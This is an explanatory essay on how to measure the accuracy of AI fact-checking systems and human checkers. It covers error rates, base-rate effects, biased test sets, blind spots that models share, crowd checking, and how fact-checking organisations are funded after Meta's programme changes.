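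### Comparing verdicts with reference labels

Testing the verifier on errors that AI systems actually made is more realistic. People first judge each claim and settle their disagreements by adjudication. Their final verdict is the reference label, which is treated as correct for the test. The verifier then judges the same claims without seeing the labels.

Hobbs and Hinson tested their company's system, GauntletScore, in this way on a public collection of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document. Human labellers had decided whether each document supported its claim. GauntletScore combines the answers of three AI models. On their own, two of those models each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and flagged about 67% of the unsupported ones. If we treat "unsupported" as "false", their specificity was about 89% and their sensitivity about 67%.

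The usual score for this collection is balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, and here it is 78%. A verifier with the rates reversed, 67% specificity and 89% sensitivity, would also score 78%. But it would give users three times as many false alarms, wrongly flagging 33% of supported claims instead of 11%.

The third model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% and this model 79.6%. GauntletScore accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. It rejects fewer claims because it counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Which verifier is better depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, and users can choose only if the tester publishes both error rates.

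GauntletScore's balanced accuracy also varied greatly across the collection's 11 datasets, from 60% on one to 91% on another (random guessing would score 50%). A sensitivity or specificity measured on one kind of claim may therefore be badly wrong for another. A separate problem is that developers can adjust a system until it matches the test labels. To guard against this, Hobbs and Hinson fixed the system's version before the first test claim and ran the whole set once.

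### Two checkers on one text

Sometimes nobody has planted errors or prepared labels, but two people can check the same text separately. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second checker found 24 of the first checker's 40 errors, or 60%. If that checker finds 60% of all errors, and found 30, the text must contain 30 / 0.6 = 50. The general formula is

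estimated total = (first checker's errors × second checker's errors) / shared errors

or 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain. The overlap also gives each checker's sensitivity, which is 80% for the first (24 of the second checker's 30) and 60% for the second. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

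Chance alone could make the estimate of 50 errors too high or too low by about five. The checkers have already found 46, so between zero and about nine could remain.

The estimate also assumes that an error missed by one checker is no harder than any other for the second to find, which is often untrue. Suppose the text contained another 20 errors that neither checker could have found, because both relied on the same archive. Their lists and the estimate of 50 would be the same as before, but the text would contain 70 errors, with 24 still unfound.

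An example from *Der Spiegel* shows how an archive can create such a blind spot. A writer had called coffee the world's second-largest commodity market after oil. The magazine's archive contained 29 articles that agreed, none of which gave a source. Two checkers who relied on the archive alone would both have passed the claim. The checker, Klaus Falkenberg, also consulted United Nations trade figures, which put coffee behind wheat, soya and several other farm products, and the sentence was cut. The fact-checking guide that describes his search contains a small error, because it says coffee ranked fifth but names five products ahead of it.

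Smaller differences in difficulty have the same effect. Both checkers catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap look large and the total look small. The estimate is therefore usually best read as a minimum. It can be too high, however, if the checkers have different strengths. If one concentrates on figures and the other on quotations, for example, they will find few of the same errors even if together they miss very few.

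False alarms also make the estimate too high. Suppose six of the errors the first checker reported and three of the second's turn out to be correct statements, none of them on both lists. Removing them lowers the estimate from 50 to 34 × 27 / 24, or about 38. Someone needs to confirm each reported error before using the formula, particularly since even experts often disagree about whether a claim is false.

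### False alarms when few claims are false

Even when a verifier's sensitivity and specificity are known, the share of claims it flags in a large set can be far from the base rate, which is the share that are actually false. This happens when false claims are rare. If 2% of 10,000 claims are false, a verifier with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 150 false claims and 490 true ones, or 6.4% of the total.

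| | False claims | True claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 150 | 490 | 640 |
| Accepted as true | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The verifier catches 150 of the 200 false claims. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 true ones, which is 490 claims, so fewer than a quarter of its 640 flags are correct. It flags 6.4% of all claims as false, more than three times the actual rate of 2%.

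If 20% of the claims had been false, the same verifier would have flagged 1,500 false claims and 400 true ones. Its estimated error rate would have been 19%, close to the true rate, and almost four in five flags would have been correct. A verifier that does very well on a test set with many errors can therefore be badly misleading on ordinary AI answers, where errors are less common.

The reported figure can be corrected. Let *p* be the true share of false claims and *q* the share that the verifier flags. The flags come from false claims that it catches and true claims that it gets wrong:

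*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.064 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. The numerator is the 6.4% of claims that the verifier flagged minus the expected false alarms, which are about 5% of all claims. Only about 1.4% remains, so a small error in the estimated false alarms causes a proportionally much larger error in the result.

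| Specificity the verifier assumes | Corrected share of false claims |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.9% |
| 94% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 4.7% |

A negative share is impossible, so a verifier who gets one can tell that one of the rates is wrong, but the other wrong answers in the table look plausible.

Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the verifier assumed 65% or 85% instead of 75%, the corrected share would be 2.3% or 1.8%.

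Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point would require testing the verifier on more than 1,800 true claims. With 240 true claims, the margin of error is nearly three points either way, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to almost 6%.

When false claims are rare, it is often better to have a person recheck every flag. In the example, they would check 640 claims and confirm that 150 are false. Dividing 150 by the sensitivity of 75% gives 200 false claims, or 2%, without using the specificity. The 50 missed errors are harder to find because they are scattered among 9,360 accepted claims. A random sample of 500 accepted claims would contain only two or three errors, so planted errors or labelled claims are still the better way to measure sensitivity.

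### The accuracy of NewsBench's judge

NewsBench is a good case to try this on, because Wilde and colleagues tested their AI judge before using it on about 12,500 answers. Their test set contained about 300 claims with adjudicated labels, 20% of them false. They report the judge's performance mainly as a macro F1 of 0.69. The F1 for "false" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of false claims that the judge finds. The F1 for "true" verdicts is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two.

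That score does not reveal how the judge's errors divide between missed falsehoods and false alarms, but other published averages do. The average of the judge's sensitivity and specificity was 0.75, so they add up to 1.50. The average weighted by the number of claims of each kind was 0.74, which means that

0.2 × sensitivity + 0.8 × specificity = 0.74

Both equations hold if sensitivity is about 77% and specificity about 73%. Rounding in the published averages could shift either by about two points. The small number of claims adds more uncertainty, with a margin of about 11 points for sensitivity and six for specificity.

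The judge caught about 46 of the 60 false claims and wrongly flagged about 64 of the 240 true ones. The experts agreed with only 42% of its flags. The weighted average, 74%, is also the judge's overall accuracy. A judge that accepted every claim would have been right 80% of the time on this test set but caught no errors.

These rates cannot hold for the full set of answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 27% of true claims, it would report a false-claim rate of 27% even for a model that never made a mistake. The share of claims it actually flagged ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7. Putting Claude's figure into the correction formula gives a false-claim rate of minus 45%.

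Even if every flag on Claude's claims was wrong, the judge still accepted at least about 95% of Claude's true claims. For GPT-5.5, the minimum is 99%. So the judge's specificity was much higher on the full data than the 73% it achieved on the test set.

The higher proportion of false claims in the test set doesn't explain this, because specificity is calculated only from true claims. If the 240 true claims in the test set had been a random sample of all the true claims, the judge should have done about equally well on both groups. The ones in the test set were probably harder. This could happen if, for example, the researchers looked for false claims among those that had already raised doubts, since many of these would be true but hard to verify. The paper doesn't explain how they found the false claims. The judge may also have behaved differently in the full run.

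A small number of hard claims can make this much difference. Suppose that one true claim in ten is hard, and that the judge wrongly flags 27% of the hard ones but only 0.5% of the rest. It would then flag about 3.2% of all true claims (0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 0.5%), giving it a specificity of about 97%. On a test set of only hard claims, its specificity would be 73%.

Test sets rich in hard or false claims are still necessary. If 2% of claims are false, 300 chosen at random would include about six false ones, far too few to measure sensitivity. Hard claims also show developers where a judge needs improvement. But a verifier who wants to estimate the error rate in ordinary answers also needs a second set of claims, drawn at random from those answers, to measure specificity. A verifier who records how likely each claim was to be chosen can combine the two sets by weighting each claim to match how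 common its kind is in ordinary use.

### When the reference label is wrong

All these calculations depend on the labels being right, and many of NewsBench's were doubtful. The senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 disputed flags and judged 60% of them correct or arguable. Wilde and colleagues add these to the flags that the experts had already agreed with, and conclude that roughly 85% of all flags were correct or defensible.

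That would require the experts to have agreed with a little over 60% of the flags at first, but on the test set they agreed with about 42%. The test set would also have produced only about 64 disputed flags, so most of the 200 must have come from elsewhere, and the 85% shouldn't be read as a result for the test set.

We can still estimate how much wrong labels could matter there. If 60% of the 64 disputed flags were correct, about 38 claims would move from the true column to the false one. The judge would then have caught 84 of 98 false claims, a sensitivity of 86%, and accepted 176 of 202 true ones, a specificity of 87%. Both rates are much better than before, but a judge that wrongly flagged 13% of true claims would still report far more than 4.3%, so wrong labels can explain only part of the gap between the test set and the full data.

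This recalculation also favors the judge because it treats arguable objections as correct, when some may not be. The review covered only claims that the experts accepted and the judge rejected. Nobody reports a similar review of the claims that the experts called false and the judge accepted, or of those that both accepted. Reopening a label only when the judge has objected to it can raise the judge's specificity but can't lower it.

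The true false-claim rates therefore remain uncertain. Suppose the judge does find 77% of false claims. If 42% of its flags on Claude's answers were right, about 2.3% of Claude's claims were false. If 85% were right, about 4.8% were false. The published 4.30% lies within that range. The fivefold gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 would remain despite errors of this size if the judge's error rates were the same for both models.

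When false claims are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort a verifier's score. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and that the experts label all 20 correctly but mislabel 1% of the 980 true claims as false. The experts have then labeled about 30 claims false. A perfect verifier would flag only the 20 that are actually false, so it would appear to miss a third of the errors. A worse verifier that made the same mistakes as the experts would score higher.

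Answer keys taken from published reports can be wrong in the same way. When a chatbot was marked wrong for contradicting BBC Hindi about India's merchant mariners, the key measured agreement with the BBC, which is usually a good sign that an answer is true but doesn't guarantee it.

One of the 11 datasets in Hobbs and Hinson's test may have a similar problem. On ExpertQA, the six best systems on the public leaderboard all scored between 59% and 61%, and so did GauntletScore. Most of these systems scored close to 90% on some of the other datasets. When systems from different companies all do little better than guessing on the same claims, the claims may be exceptionally hard or the labels may be unreliable, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

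Someone has to recheck the claims to find out. A reviewer could assess the disagreements between the verifier and the labels, along with a random sample of claims on which they agree, without knowing which verdict came from which source. In NewsBench's test set, there would be about 78 disagreements, made up of the 64 disputed flags and the 14 falsehoods that the judge accepted. Adding 50 of the agreed claims would bring the total to about 130, less than half the number originally labelled.

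## Checking at volume with people and with AI

One person would need a few days to recheck 130 claims. Chatbots make far more claims than that every second, and careful checking has always needed a lot of people.

### What human checking costs

McIntosh writes in *What's a Fact Anyway* that *The New Yorker*'s checking department has nearly thirty people, almost all of them full time. Most facts are fairly easy to check now that so much is online, but a long article can contain thousands of them. Helfand (2025) writes in *Vaunted* that his article had 79 errors when he handed it in, and that being checked by the colleague who fixed them involves "maybe a dozen hours on the phone".

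*Der Spiegel* had about 70 people in its fact-checking department in 2017, according to Digiday's *Inside Spiegel's 70-person fact-checking team*. Many had doctorates in the fields they covered, and the department's database added 60,000 articles and official documents every week. When checkers had only about half an hour for an online article, they prioritized dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of the sources.

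Science publications paid their checkers an average of $27.76 an hour in 2018, with rates from $15 to $50, according to CJR's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018), which reports on Borel's survey. Checking a date in an official record might take one minute, and checking a quotation whose recording is hard to find might take an hour. If the average claim takes ten minutes, checking an answer with 17 claims would take 2 hours 50 minutes and cost about $79 at the average rate.

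| Minutes per claim | Time per answer | Wages for one checker | Wages for two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 25 min | $39 | $79 |
| 10 | 2 h 50 min | $79 | $157 |
| 20 | 5 h 40 min | $157 | $315 |

The EBU's journalists sometimes needed several hours to check one answer, so ten minutes per claim is not excessive. The table leaves out editors, software and eight years of wage growth.

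### What ten people can and cannot do

Ten checkers who each spend 1,600 hours a year on checking can together check 96,000 claims, or about 5,600 answers. Most fact-checking organisations are no bigger than this. Of the 141 organisations in 71 countries surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The ten checkers' yearly output therefore equals about a fifth of a second of ChatGPT's traffic. That traffic has probably grown since. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than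 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often as time goes on.

Most messages don't lead to an answer with 17 checkable claims, since many people want help with writing or code. But even if only one message in a hundred did, people would have to check 25 million answers a day. That would take about 16 million full-time checkers and cost almost $2 billion a day in wages.

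Sampling avoids this problem, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many answers the chatbot gives. The earlier sample of about 2,900 claims, enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point, would take one checker about 485 hours and cost $13,500. The ten-person organisation could check 33 such samples a year, or 16 with two people on every claim. It could compare several chatbots and track them over time. Its staff could also write standards for other verifiers, settle disputed verdicts and produce reference labels for testing AI checkers.

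A particular user could not learn from checks on a random sample whether the answer on their screen is right. The checks would also probably miss rare errors. A dangerous mistake that occurs in one of every 100,000 answers would reach 25,000 people a day at ChatGPT's volume, but a random sample of 5,600 answers would have only about a 5% chance of including it.

### How an AI checker works

An AI checker goes through much the same steps as a person. First, a language model splits the answer into claims and discards those too vague to check. The system then searches the web or a set of documents for passages that might be relevant to each claim. Next, a model compares the claim with each passage and classifies the passage as supporting it, contradicting it or doing neither. Finally, the system combines these results into a verdict or gives no verdict.

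Each step can fail. If the extractor leaves out a claim, nobody checks it. If the search returns several news reports that repeat the same misquotation, as it might for Justin Trudeau's remark about tariffs, the checker can confirm a false claim with real sources.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failures in the last two steps. One claim was that two named men had gone to jail for eight months after throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentences but did not name the men. A small model accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while a larger one classed the information as insufficient.

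Another claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The researchers had deliberately supplied only passages about other subjects, including one that mentioned a prank website called React 365. One of their systems quoted that passage as evidence that the claim came from a prank website, and labelled the claim false. The quotation was genuine, so a program that only checked that it appeared in the source would have passed it.

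In a third case, the claim put tourism's share of Kenya's economy at 24%, while the evidence put it at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three models, each used on its own, correctly rejected the claim. A more elaborate system reached no verdict because one of its rules blocked numerical comparisons over a period that the claim did not mention.

### Larger models, more roles and second opinions

Someone who wants better verdicts can use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or give several copies different roles. Pavlíček and colleagues compared these options on 300 claims from published fact-checks. They gave every system the same evidence for each claim, mixed with irrelevant passages. The main models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

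In the arrangement with several roles, called a Tribunal, two models propose quotations for or against the claim. A third model, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which side it was meant to support. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are real and works out the verdict. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, as a measure of computation.

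| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Larger model, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Small model, majority of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Small model, overruled whenever the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger model did worse mainly because it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the small one. When it committed to a verdict, it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the small model. The Tribunal also lost most of its points by abstaining. Asking the small model five times cost about five times as much and got ten more claims right. That gain is modest, since reordering the passages changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of the claims.

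These results show that a verifier can't assume a more expensive checker is better without testing it on the kind of claim in question. They don't show that larger models are worse in general, because all the models tested were small by current standards and ran in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers had also developed the instructions on the 9-billion-parameter model.

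GauntletScore runs two fast models on every claim and uses its slower, most expensive model only if the first two do not both accept the claim with high confidence. Hobbs and Hinson report that the fast models settled 5,911 of the 29,320 claims by themselves and were right on 98.7% of those. The slower model had to check the other four-fifths.

Over the whole test, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy of 79.51% about equalled the best published system's 79.45%. Its lead was largest on summaries of full-length news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and missed 24, while one of its fast models alone caught 21. Reading long summaries one sentence at a time helped it isolate a single wrong detail. Hobbs and Hinson sell the product they were testing.

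Both tests supplied the evidence, so they measured only how well the systems judged claims against it. Finding the evidence may be the harder part. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged claims using passages that software had retrieved from archived web pages. The model was right on 50 of the first 100 claims and 39 of the second 100. A system that always answered "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60.

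A second model can find errors that the first missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 12 news articles, using a list of 43 errors drawn from PolitiFact's analyses. GPT-5.4 found 33 of the errors (76.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 found 24 (55.8%). Both models found 20 of the same errors, so together they found 37 (86.0%).

Part of that gain may come from having more reviews. Each model reviewed every article three times, so the combined figure is based on six reviews and the 76.7% on only three. Only 12.7% to 15.5% of the reviewers' findings matched a listed error, so a person would have had to read about seven findings to confirm one. Some of the rest may have been real errors that PolitiFact had not mentioned.

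Song's main experiment is a fairer comparison. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been due to chance. Adding GPT-5.4 may have helped because it reviewed these texts better than Claude, not because it was a different model.

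### Checking 466,769 claims by machine

Researchers already use AI to check more claims than people practically could. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. To measure the accuracy of the models' arguments, they used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. At ten minutes a claim, a ten-person organisation would have needed almost five years and $2.2 million in wages to check them all.

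Two professional fact-checkers then tested the procedure on 198 of the models' messages. They counted the claims in each message and scored the claims' accuracy without relying on GPT-4o. The average of their scores correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores, and their counts correlated at 0.87 with its counts.

These correlations mean that GPT-4o and the fact-checkers ranked the messages in much the same order, but they don't show whether GPT-4o's scores were too high or too low overall. A checker that scored every message 20 points lower than the fact-checkers did would still correlate perfectly with them. The 81% is therefore less certain than a finding that one group of messages was more accurate than another.

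The choice of messages also limits what the test can show. The researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and such a wide spread usually produces a higher correlation than an ordinary sample. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test showed only how well a GPT-4o checker rated GPT-4o's own writing. It did not cover claims by Llama, Qwen, Grok or GPT-4.5, although the study compares the accuracy of different models.

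Comparisons within a single model are safer because the writer and the checker stay the same. For example, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use plenty of facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The checker might still have marked down obscure statistics because it could not find them. To rule that out, the fact-checkers could have judged individual claims from each condition and from several models, and reported the checker's sensitivity and specificity for each.

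### Errors that models share

A checker may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Two models can learn a falsehood from the same web pages, or treat the same weak evidence as proof. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Accurate models had more errors in common than weak models did.

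This concern applies to NewsBench, whose GPT-based judge rated GPT-5.5 the most accurate model. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether the judge was biased, because GPT-5.5 could have ranked first either by making the fewest errors or because the judge overlooked errors typical of GPT models.

Bias alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the published rates of 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.85% for GPT-5.5. If both models actually made false claims equally often and the judge caught 77% of Claude's, it would have had to catch only 15% of GPT-5.5's to produce those rates, leaving false alarms aside. A difference that large seems unlikely in a judge that can search the web. A smaller one could still exaggerate GPT-5.5's lead or reverse the order of two models with similar results.

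The other NewsBench judges did not simply favour their own model families. Wilde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify sources, and GPT-5.5 came third of four on source quality. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 rated Gemini slightly more neutral than Claude. But a model can recognise a government website or a loaded phrase without knowing whether a claim is true, so these results are only weak evidence about shared factual errors.

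To test whether AI judges favour models from their own family, experts would check a random sample of claims from every model without knowing which model wrote each claim or what any judge decided. Judges built on several model families would check the same claims. The GPT judge would be favouring its own family if it missed a larger share of GPT-5.5's errors than of Claude's, and a Claude judge and a Gemini judge did not show the same difference. The other judges are needed because GPT-5.5's errors might be harder for anyone to spot.

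GPT-5.5 makes so few errors that the test would take experts almost 2,000 hours. At a false-claim rate of 0.85%, they would have to check about 11,800 of its claims to find 100 false ones. Using planted errors would be faster but would not answer the question, which is about the mistakes that GPT models make themselves.

Using a judge from another company may help less than one would expect. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how far models' errors coincided:

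error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency compares two models' observed agreement, the share of claims on which both are right or both are wrong, with the agreement expected from their accuracy alone if their errors were independent. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 had an error consistency of 0.78. Their observed agreement was about 89%, and their expected agreement was about 50%. The two Qwen models scored only 0.52, despite being from the same family. Gemma and the larger Qwen gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong.

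This similarity may arise partly because both models were strict, often declining to give a verdict when the evidence was adequate. In Song's experiment, where the reviewers had to find errors, using a different model for the second review modestly reduced the average overlap in correct findings, from 52% for two reviews by Claude to 46% for one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4.

Song's planted errors also show that shared blind spots can make the two-checker estimate described earlier too low. One review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, one by GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. Someone who did not know the total would have estimated it at 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two reviews found 85 different errors, so that person would have thought 17 remained, when there were 65. Software matched the findings to the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shortfall is large.

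### Checking by crowds

Using volunteers is another way to check more claims. On the social network X, users write short corrections called Community Notes, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it also keeps many accurate notes on divisive subjects from appearing.

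The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025. More than 90% had never reached the public. Those published in 2025 took 14 days on average to appear, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

The volunteers also depend on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. The volunteers therefore cannot fully replace those organisations, because they would lose some of their best sources if the organisations closed.

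Crowds can do better when researchers choose both the raters and the material. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, small, politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans judged the same 207 articles as the professional fact-checkers. The groups' average ratings correlated with the professionals' ratings about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other. This result is useful, but the professionals often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is not a high standard.

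Community Notes works on posts that many people can see. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so a group of volunteers can't review them. A verifier could publish a sample of answers for a crowd to rate, but would still have to choose the sample and recruit raters with different views.

### When people defer to the AI

People who use an AI checker may accept its mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation from an AI did worse than readers with no help. Showing readers the retrieved passages was safer. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. Readers became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false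 ones when its verdict was uncertain.

The readers in these experiments were not professional checkers, who may be more sceptical. But professionals defer too, as the television crew did when they trusted that *Der Spiegel*'s checkers had verified Claas Relotius's story.

The opposite problem is too many false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson point out that flagging a true statement wastes an expert's time and leads people to ignore the system. If three-quarters of the flags are wrong, as in the earlier example with a 2% base rate, a tired reviewer may start dismissing them all.

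A checker's severity labels and reasoning may not help much in deciding which of its flags to take seriously. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other model families labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. A correct verdict can also rest on a bad argument. Pavlíček and colleagues read three cases in which their earlier Tribunal had corrected the single model, and found that the reasoning did not hold up in two of them.

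A verifier can reduce a reviewer's deference to the AI by providing the claim and the passages first, and revealing the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own. The same precaution makes sense when the reviewer is another model. A model shown an earlier score tends to move towards it, even when instructed to disregard it, according to research cited by Pavlíček and colleagues.

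### Dividing the work

Fact-checkers use AI mainly as an assistant. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work in 2025, and only 5.1% used none, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common uses were research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). Almost three-quarters expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, while 5.8% expected it to take the lead. Many complained that reliable tools were scarce and that languages other than English had poor support.

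A third party that checks chatbots could let AI give the first verdict on every claim and use people where their judgment adds most. Suppose it collects 100,000 claims and its AI checker flags 6.4% of them, as in the example with a 2% base rate. People would recheck all 6,400 flagged claims and a random 1,600 that the AI had accepted, without knowing which ones the AI had flagged. At ten minutes each, the 8,000 claims would take 1,333 hours, or about a month for ten people. Checking all 100,000 by hand would take them just over a year.

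The verifier would still need planted errors to measure the AI's sensitivity, and some way to notice when the arrangement had stopped working.

| Task | Who does it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standards and settle disputes | Senior fact-checkers | The same kind of claim keeps coming back for adjudication |
| Extract claims and find passages | AI, with people repeating a small sample | People find claims missing from the list, or passages about another subject |
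| Give a first verdict on every claim | Two or more AI models whose errors people have compared | The models agree with one another but miss the same planted errors |
| Recheck flags and a sample of accepted claims | People who have not seen the AI's verdict | People who later see the AI's verdict almost always change theirs to match |

Changes to the AI checker can also spoil comparisons over time. Companies update and withdraw the models that checkers run on, so Hobbs and Hinson warn that their test may not be exactly repeatable. A verifier can keep a few hundred claims with settled labels and recheck them after every update. If the checker flags more of these claims than before, a rise in a chatbot's published error rate that month may have come from the checker.

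## Paying verifiers and keeping them independent

Magazines pay their checkers from the same budget as their writers. Third-party checkers need money from somewhere else, and in 2024 the largest source of income for public fact-checkers was Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

Facebook started its Third-Party Fact-Checking Program in December 2016, with PolitiFact among the first partners. According to Catalanello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, Facebook's software picked out posts that might be false, partly from how fast they were spreading and how people responded. Each partner decided by its own standards which claims to check, then researched and rated them. The partners could not remove posts, but Facebook showed the ones rated false to fewer people and added a label that linked to the fact-check.

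Outside the United States, Meta relies on partners certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or its European counterpart, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Full Fact's *Funding* states that Meta pays the British charity according to how much checking it does for the programme. This gives Full Fact some reason to prefer claims it can settle quickly. In 2025 the fee came to £342,712, or 11% of Full Fact's income.

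Meta also decided what its partners should not check. The exclusions in Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* include minor inaccuracies, opinion and speech from politicians, and the authenticity of images that already carry Meta's AI label. The exemption for politicians covered the people FactCheck.org and PolitiFact had set out to check.

Full Fact ran into this rule during the 2019 British general election, when the Conservative Party edited footage of the Labour politician Keir Starmer to make him seem unable to answer a question about Brexit. According to *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video* (Tobitt, 2020), Full Fact didn't rate the party's own post but did rate copies that other people had posted. Facebook told it to remove those ratings. Full Fact kept its article about the video on its own website but deleted the line that gave the Facebook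 rating.

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta's fact-checking programme would end in the United States, where it had ten partners. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Donald Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and when a reporter asked whether the decision was a response to those threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." His guess doesn't establish Zuckerberg's motive. Conservatives had long complained about the partners, particularly over stories about COVID-19 and Hunter Biden's laptop, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Facebook Announces Official End Date For Fact-Checking Program*. The US programme closed in April 2025, and Meta replaced it with Community Notes modelled on X's.

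Meta kept paying partners in other countries, but their position is insecure. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026 as a step towards ending its fact-checking programme there, but gave no end date. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

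Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it once did with fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of AFP, a news agency, had checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta may be right about the volume, but its volunteers seem to be correcting different posts. The posts they missed include false claims about children's vaccines.

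### How much money fact-checkers lost

The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its signatories in February 2026 about the previous year, and 141 organisations replied.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
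| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

The average shares for 2025 add up to about 128%, so they can't all be averages over the same organisations. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, describes the 45% for 2024 as the average among organisations that took part in Meta's programme. In the survey, about 75 participants also chose a band for Meta's share of their 2025 revenue. If each was in the middle of its band, they received about 49% of their income from Meta on average. Spread over all 137 organisations that answered the revenue question, that is about 27%. Meta was therefore probably less important to the field as a whole than the published average suggests, and more important to its partners.

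Other answers show that 56.9% of these organisations got at least half their income from one source in 2025, and that revenue fell at 45.3% of them. Asked about their finances, 67.2% called themselves vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. These figures may understate the damage because organisations that had already closed could not answer.

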